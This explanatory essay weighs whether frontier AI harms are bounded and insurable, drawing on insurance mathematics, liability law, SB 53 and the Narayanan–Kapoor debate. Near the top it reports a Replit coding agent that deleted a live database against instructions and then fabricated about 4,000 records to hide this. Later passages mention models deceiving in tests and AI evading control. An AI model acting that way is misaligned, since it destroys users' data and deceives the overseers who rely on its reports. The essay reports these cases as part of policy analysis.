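# Are Most Frontier AI Harms Locally Bounded and Insurable?

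## The dispute and what "bounded" and "insurable" mean

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and the systems companies build on them, such as chatbots, coding agents and automated phone lines. These systems already cause losses. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour the discount. A coding agent from the software company Replit had been told to change nothing, but it deleted a live database and then created about 4,000 fake records to hide the deletion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues whose contributors work at insurers, universities and AI companies, describes both cases. People who build, insure and regulate AI disagree about whether such cases are representative of future harm, and the answer affects which laws and financial arrangements are worth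 setting up.

One side of the dispute holds that most frontier AI harms are locally bounded and insurable. It expects the realistic harms to come from faulty deployments, fraud and defective products. Each is a separate event in which somebody gets hurt or loses money, a court or claims adjuster can work out why, and the total loss is limited. Industrial societies have dealt with such events for more than a century, including those caused by boilers and cars. Liability law puts the cost on the party that could have prevented the harm, inspectors check that the machinery is sound, and insurers spread the remaining losses over everyone who runs the same risk, charging the careless more. This side argues that the same process can work for AI, and that a regime designed around global catastrophe would burden a useful technology because of events nobody has seen.

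The other side thinks the boiler is the wrong comparison. A boiler explosion damages one building, but thousands of companies run on the same few AI models, and one defect could affect all of them in an afternoon. A capable model could also help a malicious user attack a power grid or make a pathogen. Some researchers also warn of loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. People on this side can accept that small harms are far more numerous, but they want policy to start from the possibility of disaster. They argue that one disaster could outweigh all the small harms combined, and could leave no solvent company to sue and no insurer able to pay.

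Many people accept parts of both positions. Trout and colleagues describe false answers, leaked customer data and deleted code as "bread and butter" losses that a healthy insurance market should handle, but in the same report they expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI-enabled bioterrorism or loss of control. Much of the dispute is therefore about what share of harms falls into each group. The answer can depend on whether "most" refers to incidents or losses, since 999 incidents in 1,000 can be small while the remaining one causes the bulk of the loss (statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed). The first position also describes harms as both "bounded" and "insurable", which are different properties.

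### How insurance works

An insurer takes over someone else's possible loss in return for a fixed payment, the premium. That alone would only move the risk. Insurance also involves pooling, as Saylor Academy's *The Insurance Solution and Institutions* explains. The insurer takes on many similar risks, and their total is much easier to predict than any one of them. By the law of large numbers, the relative variation around the average shrinks as the number of cases grows.

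If an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, and the losses are independent, it should expect 100 losses a year, costing $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how much the total typically varies from that expected figure, is $1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million. Total claims therefore fall between $90 million and $110 million in about two years out of three, whereas each company on its own would lose either nothing or $1 million.

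If the insurer charged each company only its expected loss, $10,000, its premiums would not cover its claims in roughly half of all years. So it also needs capital, which is money that investors put at risk to cover the shortfall in those years. Regulators set a minimum amount. In Britain, the PRA Rulebook requires enough capital for a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024), a law firm's guide to these rules, explains this as surviving all but the risks that occur less than once in 200 years.

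For the pool of 10,000 companies, a 1-in-200 year means claims about 2.58 standard deviations above the average, or roughly $126 million. The expected-loss part of the premiums supplies $100 million of that, and capital has to supply the other $26 million. Investors want a return for exposing their money, and 10% a year is a realistic figure: Musselwhite (2026) reported that the broker Guy Carpenter put the cost of equity for reinsurers at 9.7% in 2025 and 10.5% in 2026. Ten per cent of $26 million is $2.6 million, or $260 per policy. The premium therefore comes to about $10,260, before the insurer's expenses. (An exact count, without the bell-curve approximation, adds no more than about ten dollars. Actual capital rules also take in risks that this simple pool lacks, such as a fall in the value of the insurer's investments.)

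Insurance costs more per policy in a small pool. With only 100 such policies, expected claims total $1 million, and the standard deviation is about the same size. A 1-in-200 year brings four claims, and the same calculation gives a premium of about $13,000. Customers of the large pool pay more than a fifth less because claims are independent. If a single failure could strike many of the policies together, adding policies would no longer smooth out the total, and a $260 charge for bad years would be far too small.

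The contract then narrows what the insurer covers. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, whatever the size of the harm. A deductible is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from the policy. The insurer can also pass on part of its own risk by buying insurance from another company, called a reinsurer.

Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party insurance covers damage to the policyholder's own systems, property or operations, so the owner of the database that Replit's agent deleted would claim on this kind of policy. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder harms someone else and is held legally responsible, as Air Canada was. If no court would hold the policyholder responsible, the liability insurer owes nothing, and victims must rely on their own first-party insurance, if they have any.

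### The conditions of insurability

Insurability is the degree to which insurers can cover a risk at a premium that buyers will pay and insurers can survive on. The standard conditions, which Trout and colleagues set out in their glossary, describe something close to the pool above:

- There are many exposures (people, buildings or companies that might suffer the loss), and they are similar and independent.
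- Losses happen by accident.
- Each loss has a definite time, place, cause and amount.
- Someone can calculate the chance of loss.
- The premium is affordable.

The textbook section *Ideal Requisites for Insurability* adds that an insurable risk should ideally be one that cannot cause a catastrophe, meaning a loss that could threaten the insurer's solvency.

A small error in estimating the chance of loss can ruin an insurer. The insurer of the 10,000 companies collects $102.6 million in premiums and holds about $26 million in capital, so it can pay about $128 million in claims. If the true chance of loss is 1.3% rather than 1%, claims in an average year come to $130 million, more than the insurer can pay. Insurers have enough history with car accidents to tell those two rates apart, but according to the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, they don't have enough with generative AI.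 The association assessed generative AI against nine criteria of insurability that the scholar Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. It found that loss data were scarce, applications were too varied to form a uniform pool, and the law on copyright and liability was still changing. Insurers can respond by charging extra for the uncertainty, which prices out smaller buyers, or by keeping coverage limits low.

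Berliner's criteria also cover what the insurer and the insured know about each other. An insured company may take less care with its AI system (moral hazard), and the companies with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy insurance (adverse selection). In the pool above, every member had the same 1% chance of loss. If half had a 0.5% chance and half had a 1.5% chance, and the insurer couldn't tell them apart, the safer half would find the $10,260 premium too high and leave. The expected loss on each remaining policy would then be $15,000.

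Hardly any risk meets every condition. *Ideal Requisites for Insurability* describes the list as an ideal, and private insurers do cover risks that fail some item on it, such as disability, which is not a definite loss. In *What is (re)Insurable?* (2021), Gutterman, a former president of the Society of Actuaries, sees no bright line between insurable and uninsurable risks. Gutterman's homeowners' association in fire-prone Utah approached 80 insurers and found one willing to cover it. The next year, after the association had put on a new roof, many more were ready to quote, at much lower rates, even though fire as a category of risk had not changed. It seems fair to conclude that insurers may cover an AI risk they refuse today once it has been reduced, but this gives no reason to expect that every risk can be reduced enough.

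### Four tests for a bounded harm

Boundedness is a property of the harm itself, whoever pays for it, while insurability concerns the bargain between an insurer and a buyer. A harm is locally bounded when it has a limited number of victims, a limited size, a traceable cause and an end. The number of victims and the size are matters of degree, and a reasonable yardstick for size is whether the responsible company and its insurers could pay the whole bill. A cause is traceable if an investigator can follow the harm back to a particular system and to someone's decision to build it or use it that way. A harm has an end if it stops growing once someone corrects the fault, and if it does not set off further harms of the same kind.

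The Air Canada refund passes every test. The security firm CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 had an obvious cause and came to an end, but it hit many companies at once and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, according to estimates cited by Trout and colleagues. Loss of control fails the last test by definition, because nobody has a clear way to stop it.

A harm can also fail these tests without being a disaster. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) includes discrimination by software that screens job applications among its everyday problems. Each rejected applicant loses one chance at one job, but there may be tens of thousands of them, they may never learn why they were rejected, and the harm continues as long as employers use the software. Defenders of the first position in the dispute therefore have to show both that catastrophes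 are a minor part of AI harm and that the many smaller harms are separate events with identifiable causes.

The tests apply to events rather than to products. The same chatbot can cause a thousand bounded harms and could conceivably contribute to an unbounded one, so anyone who calls a product's harms bounded is making a forecast about everything it will do.

### Where the two properties come apart

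Defamation by a chatbot is about as bounded as a harm can be. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a man sued over statements ChatGPT generated. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over fabricated claims in its AI search feature that, according to Trout and colleagues, cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Each case has one plaintiff and one defendant, the offending text is on record, and the defendant can block the statement.

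An underwriter would still struggle to set a premium. Past cases are few, courts have not settled when a developer is liable for what its model writes, and the damages depend on what the victim had to lose, which the insurer cannot know in advance. The Geneva Association lists defamation and misinformation among the liabilities that make generative AI harder to insure than older, narrower AI, but it expects losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term. Those estimates would help if next year's systems resembled this year's. Trout and colleagues doubt they will, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, so actuarial tables will lag behind. Defamation may still be one of the easier cases, because the damage a false statement does to its victim probably changes more slowly than the software that produces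 it.

Hurricanes, by contrast, break the first condition on the textbook list, because each one harms an enormous number of victims within the same few days. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, several insurers could not withstand the losses. Private companies still insure hurricane winds on a large scale, with reinsurance behind them. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* cites an estimate from the reinsurer Swiss Re of $148 billion in insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide for 2026. Flood looks like a similar risk, but private insurers in the United States left homeowners' flood cover to a federal programme.

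Neither side of the dispute can therefore reach its conclusion from boundedness alone. Evidence that AI harms are small and separate does not establish that insurers will cover them at a price anybody wants to pay, and insurers may still be able to do something about the harms that are huge and correlated. They already cover hurricanes, but they can draw on long weather records, and no storm covers the whole planet. Failures in a widely used AI model have no comparable record and no such geographic limit.

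### Selling a policy and covering a harm

An insurer can sell a policy against almost anything if the policy limit is low enough. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a bounded maximum loss among its six criteria of insurability. A policy limit meets that criterion by capping the insurer's loss, but it doesn't limit the harm itself.

Suppose an AI company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and an insurer offers it liability cover with a limit of $50 million. The insurer's expected payout is $50,000 a year, so it can quote a sensible premium. But the expected harm is $10 million a year, so the premium, and any incentive it gives the company to be careful, reflects only 0.5% of the risk. If the event happens, the other $9.95 billion comes out of the company's own assets until they run out, and victims or taxpayers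 bear the rest. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. The threat of liability deters such a company less than it should.

Knowing whether AI companies can get insurance is not enough, because the insurance may not cover all their losses. According to EconoFact, the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance for emerging AI risks as its possible litigation might require. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, reportedly using some of its own funds.

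Policy exclusions can create the same gap. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, many homeowners on the US Gulf Coast found that their insurance did not cover floods. The federal flood programme capped its cover at $250,000, and many of the flooded households and businesses had never bought it. Mississippi's attorney general sued the insurers, arguing that homeowners' policies should cover the flood damage. Estimates of the total economic loss exceeded $100 billion, and much of it was uninsured.

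Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. If a product page named a threat, such as hallucination (false output presented as fact), they recorded that threat as covered. They acknowledge that this measures advertised cover and sets an upper limit, because what an insurer would pay on a claim depends on the signed wording, the sublimits and the facts of the case.

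### How large is large

Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events than AI researchers do. Trout and colleagues follow the insurers and set the threshold for a catastrophe somewhere in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They use "societal-scale risk," with a threshold of about $50 billion, for what AI policy people tend to call catastrophic risk. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has its own definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

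| Size of loss | What it marks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars | Where insurers begin to speak of a catastrophe | Trout and colleagues |
| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured | "Catastrophic risk" under SB 53, for listed kinds of incident | AGORA |
| Low tens of billions | Strains private insurers without exceeding their capacity | Trout and colleagues |
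| Above about $50 billion | Societal-scale loss | Trout and colleagues |
| About $150 billion | Cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the United States, in 2026 dollars | Trout and colleagues |
| About $20 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 to the United States, in 2026 dollars | Trout and colleagues |

Trout and colleagues call the $50 billion line a rule of thumb. A loss of that size would use less than a tenth of the capital behind the world's reinsurers, which the broker Gallagher Re put at $648 billion at the end of 2025. But that capital already backs reinsurers' promises to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and other perils, and no investor would commit all of it to a single new one. Private insurers have also paid large parts of losses above the line. After the attacks of September 2001, which caused direct losses of life and property of $56 billion in 2026 dollars, they honoured their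 policies but immediately moved to exclude terrorism from new ones. The line may be best read as the size of loss beyond which private insurers cannot be relied on to keep offering cover.

SB 53's definition serves a different purpose. It determines which risks the largest AI developers must assess and publish plans for managing. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could readily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to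 which the model did not materially contribute.

Size alone therefore does not make a harm catastrophic under SB 53. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement exceeds the law's dollar threshold but involves nothing on its list. A medical system whose bad advice killed sixty patients would probably fall outside the list too, unless the system had escaped its operators' control. Ten thousand unrelated frauds of $200,000 each would total $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold individually.

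In dollar terms, SB 53's two thresholds are close to the level at which insurers begin to call a loss a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues think that current wrongful-death suits against AI companies could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each. At $10 million per death, fifty deaths would come to $500 million. An incident could therefore count as catastrophic under California law and still be a loss that private insurers can pay. The societal-scale threshold is fifty times SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

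## The argument that ordinary tools are enough

The case for handling frontier AI with ordinary tools has no single author. Lawyers defend some parts of it and insurers defend others, while the part about catastrophe comes mostly from two computer scientists who have little faith in insurance arithmetic. Put together as numbered premises, which is a reconstruction, it runs like this:

1. Realistic harms arise when someone puts a model to a particular use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, hold this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight Institute published in 2025.
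2. Courts can identify the victims and the responsible firms. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harms to be easier to trace to particular systems and companies than the harms of climate change, though not perfectly traceable.
3. Losses recur often enough for insurers to price them. Nobody named here holds this in so simple a form. Trout and colleagues think that the companies building on and using AI models are numerous enough for pooling to work, but they expect claims records to go out of date quickly and would rely heavily on tests of each system.
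4. Defences outside the model, together with slow adoption, cap the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the defences and expect the slow adoption. The word "cap" is a reconstruction, since they name no maximum loss.
5. The same tools worked on earlier technologies that met these conditions. Trout and colleagues argue this from the history of insurance. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues it from the history of liability law.

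Therefore liability law, inspection, rules for particular sectors and insurance are enough.

None of these writers draws that conclusion for all of frontier AI. Herbosch comes closest, but discusses only present-day agents and wants some legal doctrines adjusted. The argument also depends most heavily on its fourth premise, the only one that rules out a single harm large enough to defeat the conclusion. Such a harm could occur even if nearly all others come from particular uses, have identifiable culprits and recur often enough to price.

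### What liability and underwriting would do

Herbosch argues that a company about to launch an AI agent may skip a safety measure that costs more than the lawsuits it would prevent, so the law should put the cost of harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That is usually the developer, who chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost over all customers through the price. Users should be liable for risks they knowingly take, as when a doctor treats a patient solely on a chatbot's reading of the symptoms.

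American law already has two routes to roughly this result. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer or user acted unreasonably and that this caused the harm. In a products liability case, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a manufacturing defect, no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the victim generally must show that the product could reasonably have been safer. Most AI errors come from training, which courts usually class as design. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead, so the developer would pay without proof of fault.

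It may be impossible to know whether a more careful developer would have avoided a particular error. Herbosch borrows an answer from medical malpractice law, where some courts award damages for a lost chance. If careful testing would have had a 30% chance of preventing a $1 million injury, the developer would owe $300,000. Each award is too high or too low, since the testing would either have prevented the injury or not, but over many cases the developer pays about the right total, which an insurer could budget for.

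Other legal scholars prefer adapting old doctrines to inventing new ones. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to build on negligence and extend it to some economic and emotional injuries that a model causes by behaving much as a human wrongdoer would. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different doctrines for different applications and leave some to legislation. Judges already seem to be adapting old doctrines. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* describes a July 2026 study of 559 US federal opinions, in which courts relied mainly on existing law.

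This argument assumes that someone can establish who caused the harm. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that causation is hard to establish when AI products come from complex supply chains spread over many companies, and that litigation is slow and expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compare cars with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers still dispute how recommendation feeds have affected society. Some AI applications will be like cars and some like social media, so the second premise is probably true of a coding agent that deletes a customer's files and doubtful for a companion chatbot that slowly changes how millions of people behave.

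The case for underwriting is that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer to assess AI systems, but few if any hold national accreditation, and an assessor who passes a bad system doesn't pay for the damage as an insurer would. Trout and colleagues therefore expect insurers to find out which precautions work and to demand them. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, likewise urges insurers to require risk management from their clients, as cyber insurers already require security controls, instead of excluding AI from coverage. It presents this as a complement to regulation, which is a weaker claim than saying insurance would be enough.

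Liability and insurance also constrain each other. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that making businesses strictly liable for AI harms could hurt the people the rule is meant to protect, given what insurers can cover. Such a rule does little for victims if the company responsible has no insurance and too few assets to pay damages.

The legal writers who most favor these tools make an exception for catastrophes. Weil points out that a court cannot enforce an award that bankrupts the defendant, or any award after a disaster that stops the courts from working, and would reform punitive damages to make up for this. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball proposes replacing most lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each customer. An AI company would take on more of the risk for a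 florist than for a hospital. Ball says such contracts would not be well suited to something like an accidental pandemic caused by a drug company's AI-assisted research. Narayanan and Kapoor, unlike Weil and Ball, offer a reason to think that such events can be left aside.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability changes much. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

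Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the companies that deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They argue that market forces will often push these companies to be careful, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once cut corners on safety because other people bore the consequences, and those races to the bottom ended when regulation made the companies bear them. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They think Waymo's caution helped it succeed, though it is hard to be sure with so few companies.

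They also expect the effects of accidents to be felt "primarily locally". They mean that a country that deploys AI carelessly will mostly hurt itself, so countries have little reason to race each other towards lax safety rules. This is different from claiming that the harm is locally bounded, because an accident could stay inside one country and still be far too large for any company or insurer there to pay for. As an example of how an accident might become catastrophic, they describe an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale. Their remedy is to keep any company from becoming dominant enough for this to happen.

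On misuse, they argue that developers can't make a model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests, because harm depends on context. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. The main defences therefore have to be "downstream", where an attacker tries to do damage. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training stop phishing regardless of who wrote the message, and suppliers who screen orders for dangerous materials can obstruct a would-be bioterrorist regardless of what software that person used.

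Misalignment means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, without anyone intending harm. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owner would shut it down, so a system that misreads commands so badly would never reach a position where it could do great damage. They acknowledge that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard this as an engineering problem that better detection and the same downstream defences can contain. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

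Their general recommendation is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. They think that governments could not enforce such limits for long, and that a world relying on a handful of models would have single points of failure.

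In May 2026 they applied this to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), that AI was abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Their answer, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives three marks of an extraordinary measure: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They would rather have governments pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, reward experts who report software flaws, and improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

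The 2026 essay also makes the fourth premise partly a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor write that slow adoption supports their view of jobs and growth, but that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They recall that in the internet's early years defenders fell badly behind for a time, and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. So slow adoption doesn't limit the harm from deliberate attacks, and the defences that might limit it still have to be paid for and built. An insurer can't write policies on the assumption that governments will follow the recommendation.

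### Where resilience and insurance part company

Narayanan and Kapoor often appear as allies of the insurance view, but they reject one of its main tools, estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident because there have been so many, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe, they argue, has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. They also have reservations about liability, because causation is uncertain and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development.

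This is consistent with the third premise, which concerns frequent losses, but it leaves the insurer with no sound way to set the part of the premium that pays for very bad years. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding some of the losses that could cause those years, such as losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the AI model. An exclusion, like a policy limit, protects the insurer but doesn't reduce the harm.

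Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, the risks to worry about most are inequality, entrenched discrimination, job losses, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. Hardly any of these would produce an insurance claim. A newspaper that loses its readers to chatbots usually has no legal claim against anyone, and no policy pays for the weakening of a democracy. Even Weil concedes that tort law can't handle political disinformation. Someone could therefore accept all of *AI as Normal Technology* and still conclude that liability and insurance deal with the less important part of the problem.

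### Objections from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both halves of the fourth premise.

On adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal defendants, and found that most relied on statistical methods decades old. To illustrate why institutions are cautious, they also cited a tool from the health software company Epic that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases once hospitals used it. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that hospitals and courts are among the least aggressive. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical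 decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to buy anything. It also points to Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can release a capability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but its effects depend on how many use it, how much, and for what. Before GPT-5 came out in 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its more capable "thinking" models on a given day, though the release then raised that share dramatically. Surveys that find most doctors use AI include those who use it to transcribe notes, while the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12%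 in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that malpractice liability and professional codes keep doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

Those are good reasons to expect slow economic change. They also support the insurance argument for accidents, since the number of accidents should depend on how much people use AI and for what. They are less reassuring about rare, severe harms, which average adoption does little to predict. One hasty company was enough to cause the Grok episode, and one user might be enough for a serious misuse.

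The AI Futures Project's other objection is that ordinary security would fail against a hostile AI system much more capable than people. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password is enough against any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, against which nothing is enough. Ordinary security works because most attackers have limited resources and because defenders know which of their own tools they can trust. Such an AI system would remove both advantages, so the project would focus on making sure that it isn't hostile to begin with. The project also rejects the category of speculative risk, recalling that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

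Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides would only talk past each other. They reply in general terms that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in what people allow it to do and what it can reach, so it can't escape them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one.

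The two camps later set out what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best humans but faster and more cheaply. Both camps broadly expect AI to be a normal technology until such systems exist. Both also accept that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful. All the signatories agree that alignment is unsolved and that current AI systems should not control critical systems on their own.

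So the fourth premise may be true now and become false later. Insurers can cope with that better than most because they usually renew policies every year and can change the terms. But the institutions behind a large insurance market take years to build. Trout and colleagues think AI cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint statement gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. If they are right, the market would mature at about the time its assumptions stopped holding.

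### Where inspection and insurance worked

Steam boilers are the usual precedent, but boiler explosions became rare only after states made safety rules compulsory. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people. The next year a group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected boilers as well as insuring them, though owners could decline to buy the insurance. By a commonly cited count, about 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910. One of them destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote legal rules for building boilers, and a few years later American mechanical engineers published a national code, which states gradually made compulsory.

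Electrical wiring followed a similar course in less time. Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the fires that the new equipment caused, and its engineers wrote standards and certified products. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to use the laboratory's mark to decide whether to cover a building's equipment, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. Factory injuries show the effect of legal requirements more directly. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American states had clarified employers' liability and required employers to insure their workers.

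Courts also changed the law. An article in Lawfare recounts that judges adopted strict products liability because, by the mid-twentieth century, factories were selling goods by the million to customers who had no way to check them. This supports Herbosch's claim that old law can adapt to new technology, although the change took decades.

For cars, the insurers' main contribution was information. Their Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashes new models and publishes ratings, and manufacturers redesign vehicles to score better. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in vehicles from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and much of the improvement came from changes prompted by the ratings. Deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, but safety regulation and better roads also contributed. About 40,000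 people still died in car crashes in the United States in 2023. Insurance worked for cars in the sense that victims usually get some compensation and the risk declines, but a society that applied the same standard to AI would be accepting many deaths.

Anaesthesia is the most encouraging case. Malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists later worked with insurers on the Closed Claims Project, searching the files of finished malpractice cases for recurring causes. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. The project began only in the mid-1980s, so it can't explain any earlier decline, but Trout and colleagues report that experts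 widely regard it and similar efforts by doctor-owned insurers as a major cause of the improvement.

Trout and colleagues think AI insurers could learn faster than this, because the cycle of developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with about ten years for cars. Faster learning would help with faults that recur. The Closed Claims Project could find patterns because there were thousands of separate accidents, each involving one patient, and the operations were much alike. The same method would help little with kinds of failure that have happened once or never, or that each new model replaces with different ones.

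### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas over the city. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant. The gas killed several thousand people within days, and later estimates of the total reach 15,000 or more. An American court sent the victims' lawsuits to India, whose government claimed about $3.3 billion and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Press reports had put Union Carbide's liability insurance at around $200 million. More than half a million people eventually qualified for compensation, so the settlement averaged less than $1,000 each.

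The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's well for almost three months. American law limited BP's liability for economic damage to $75 million, apart from cleanup costs, as long as it had not been grossly negligent. BP waived the limit under heavy political pressure. It had bought little outside insurance and relied mainly on an insurer it owned, which covered up to $700 million per event. BP later put the total cost at about $65 billion, more than 90 times that insurer's limit.

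Both disasters came from one site, had a traceable cause and involved an identifiable company. The releases ended, although their effects lasted for years. The losses exceeded the insurance because of their size alone, without the correlation between separate customers' losses that worries AI insurers. BP's bill was above the $50 billion threshold that Trout and colleagues use for societal-scale losses. BP could pay it, over several years and by selling assets, because it was one of the largest companies in the world. A smaller operator with the same well would have gone bankrupt and left most of the bill to Gulf Coast residents and taxpayers.

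## What recorded incidents and lawsuits show

Frontier AI has not yet caused an accident on the scale of Bhopal or *Deepwater Horizon*. Most of the well-documented cases are far smaller, though only some of them are the separate, limited events that suit an insurer. Here is how seven of them fare on the four tests of a bounded harm, taking plaintiffs' allegations as true where no court has ruled:

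| Case | Limited victims | Limited size | Traceable cause | An end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's invented refund policy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Replit's deleted database | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wolf River Electric's suit against Google | Pass | Pass, but the amount is uncertain | Pass | Pass |
| A deepfake payment fraud | Pass | Pass | Usually fail | Pass |
| A wrongful-death suit over a chatbot | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Pass for one death, doubtful for the series |
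| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Fail | Unknown | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | Pass, with very many victims | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### Three cases with one victim each

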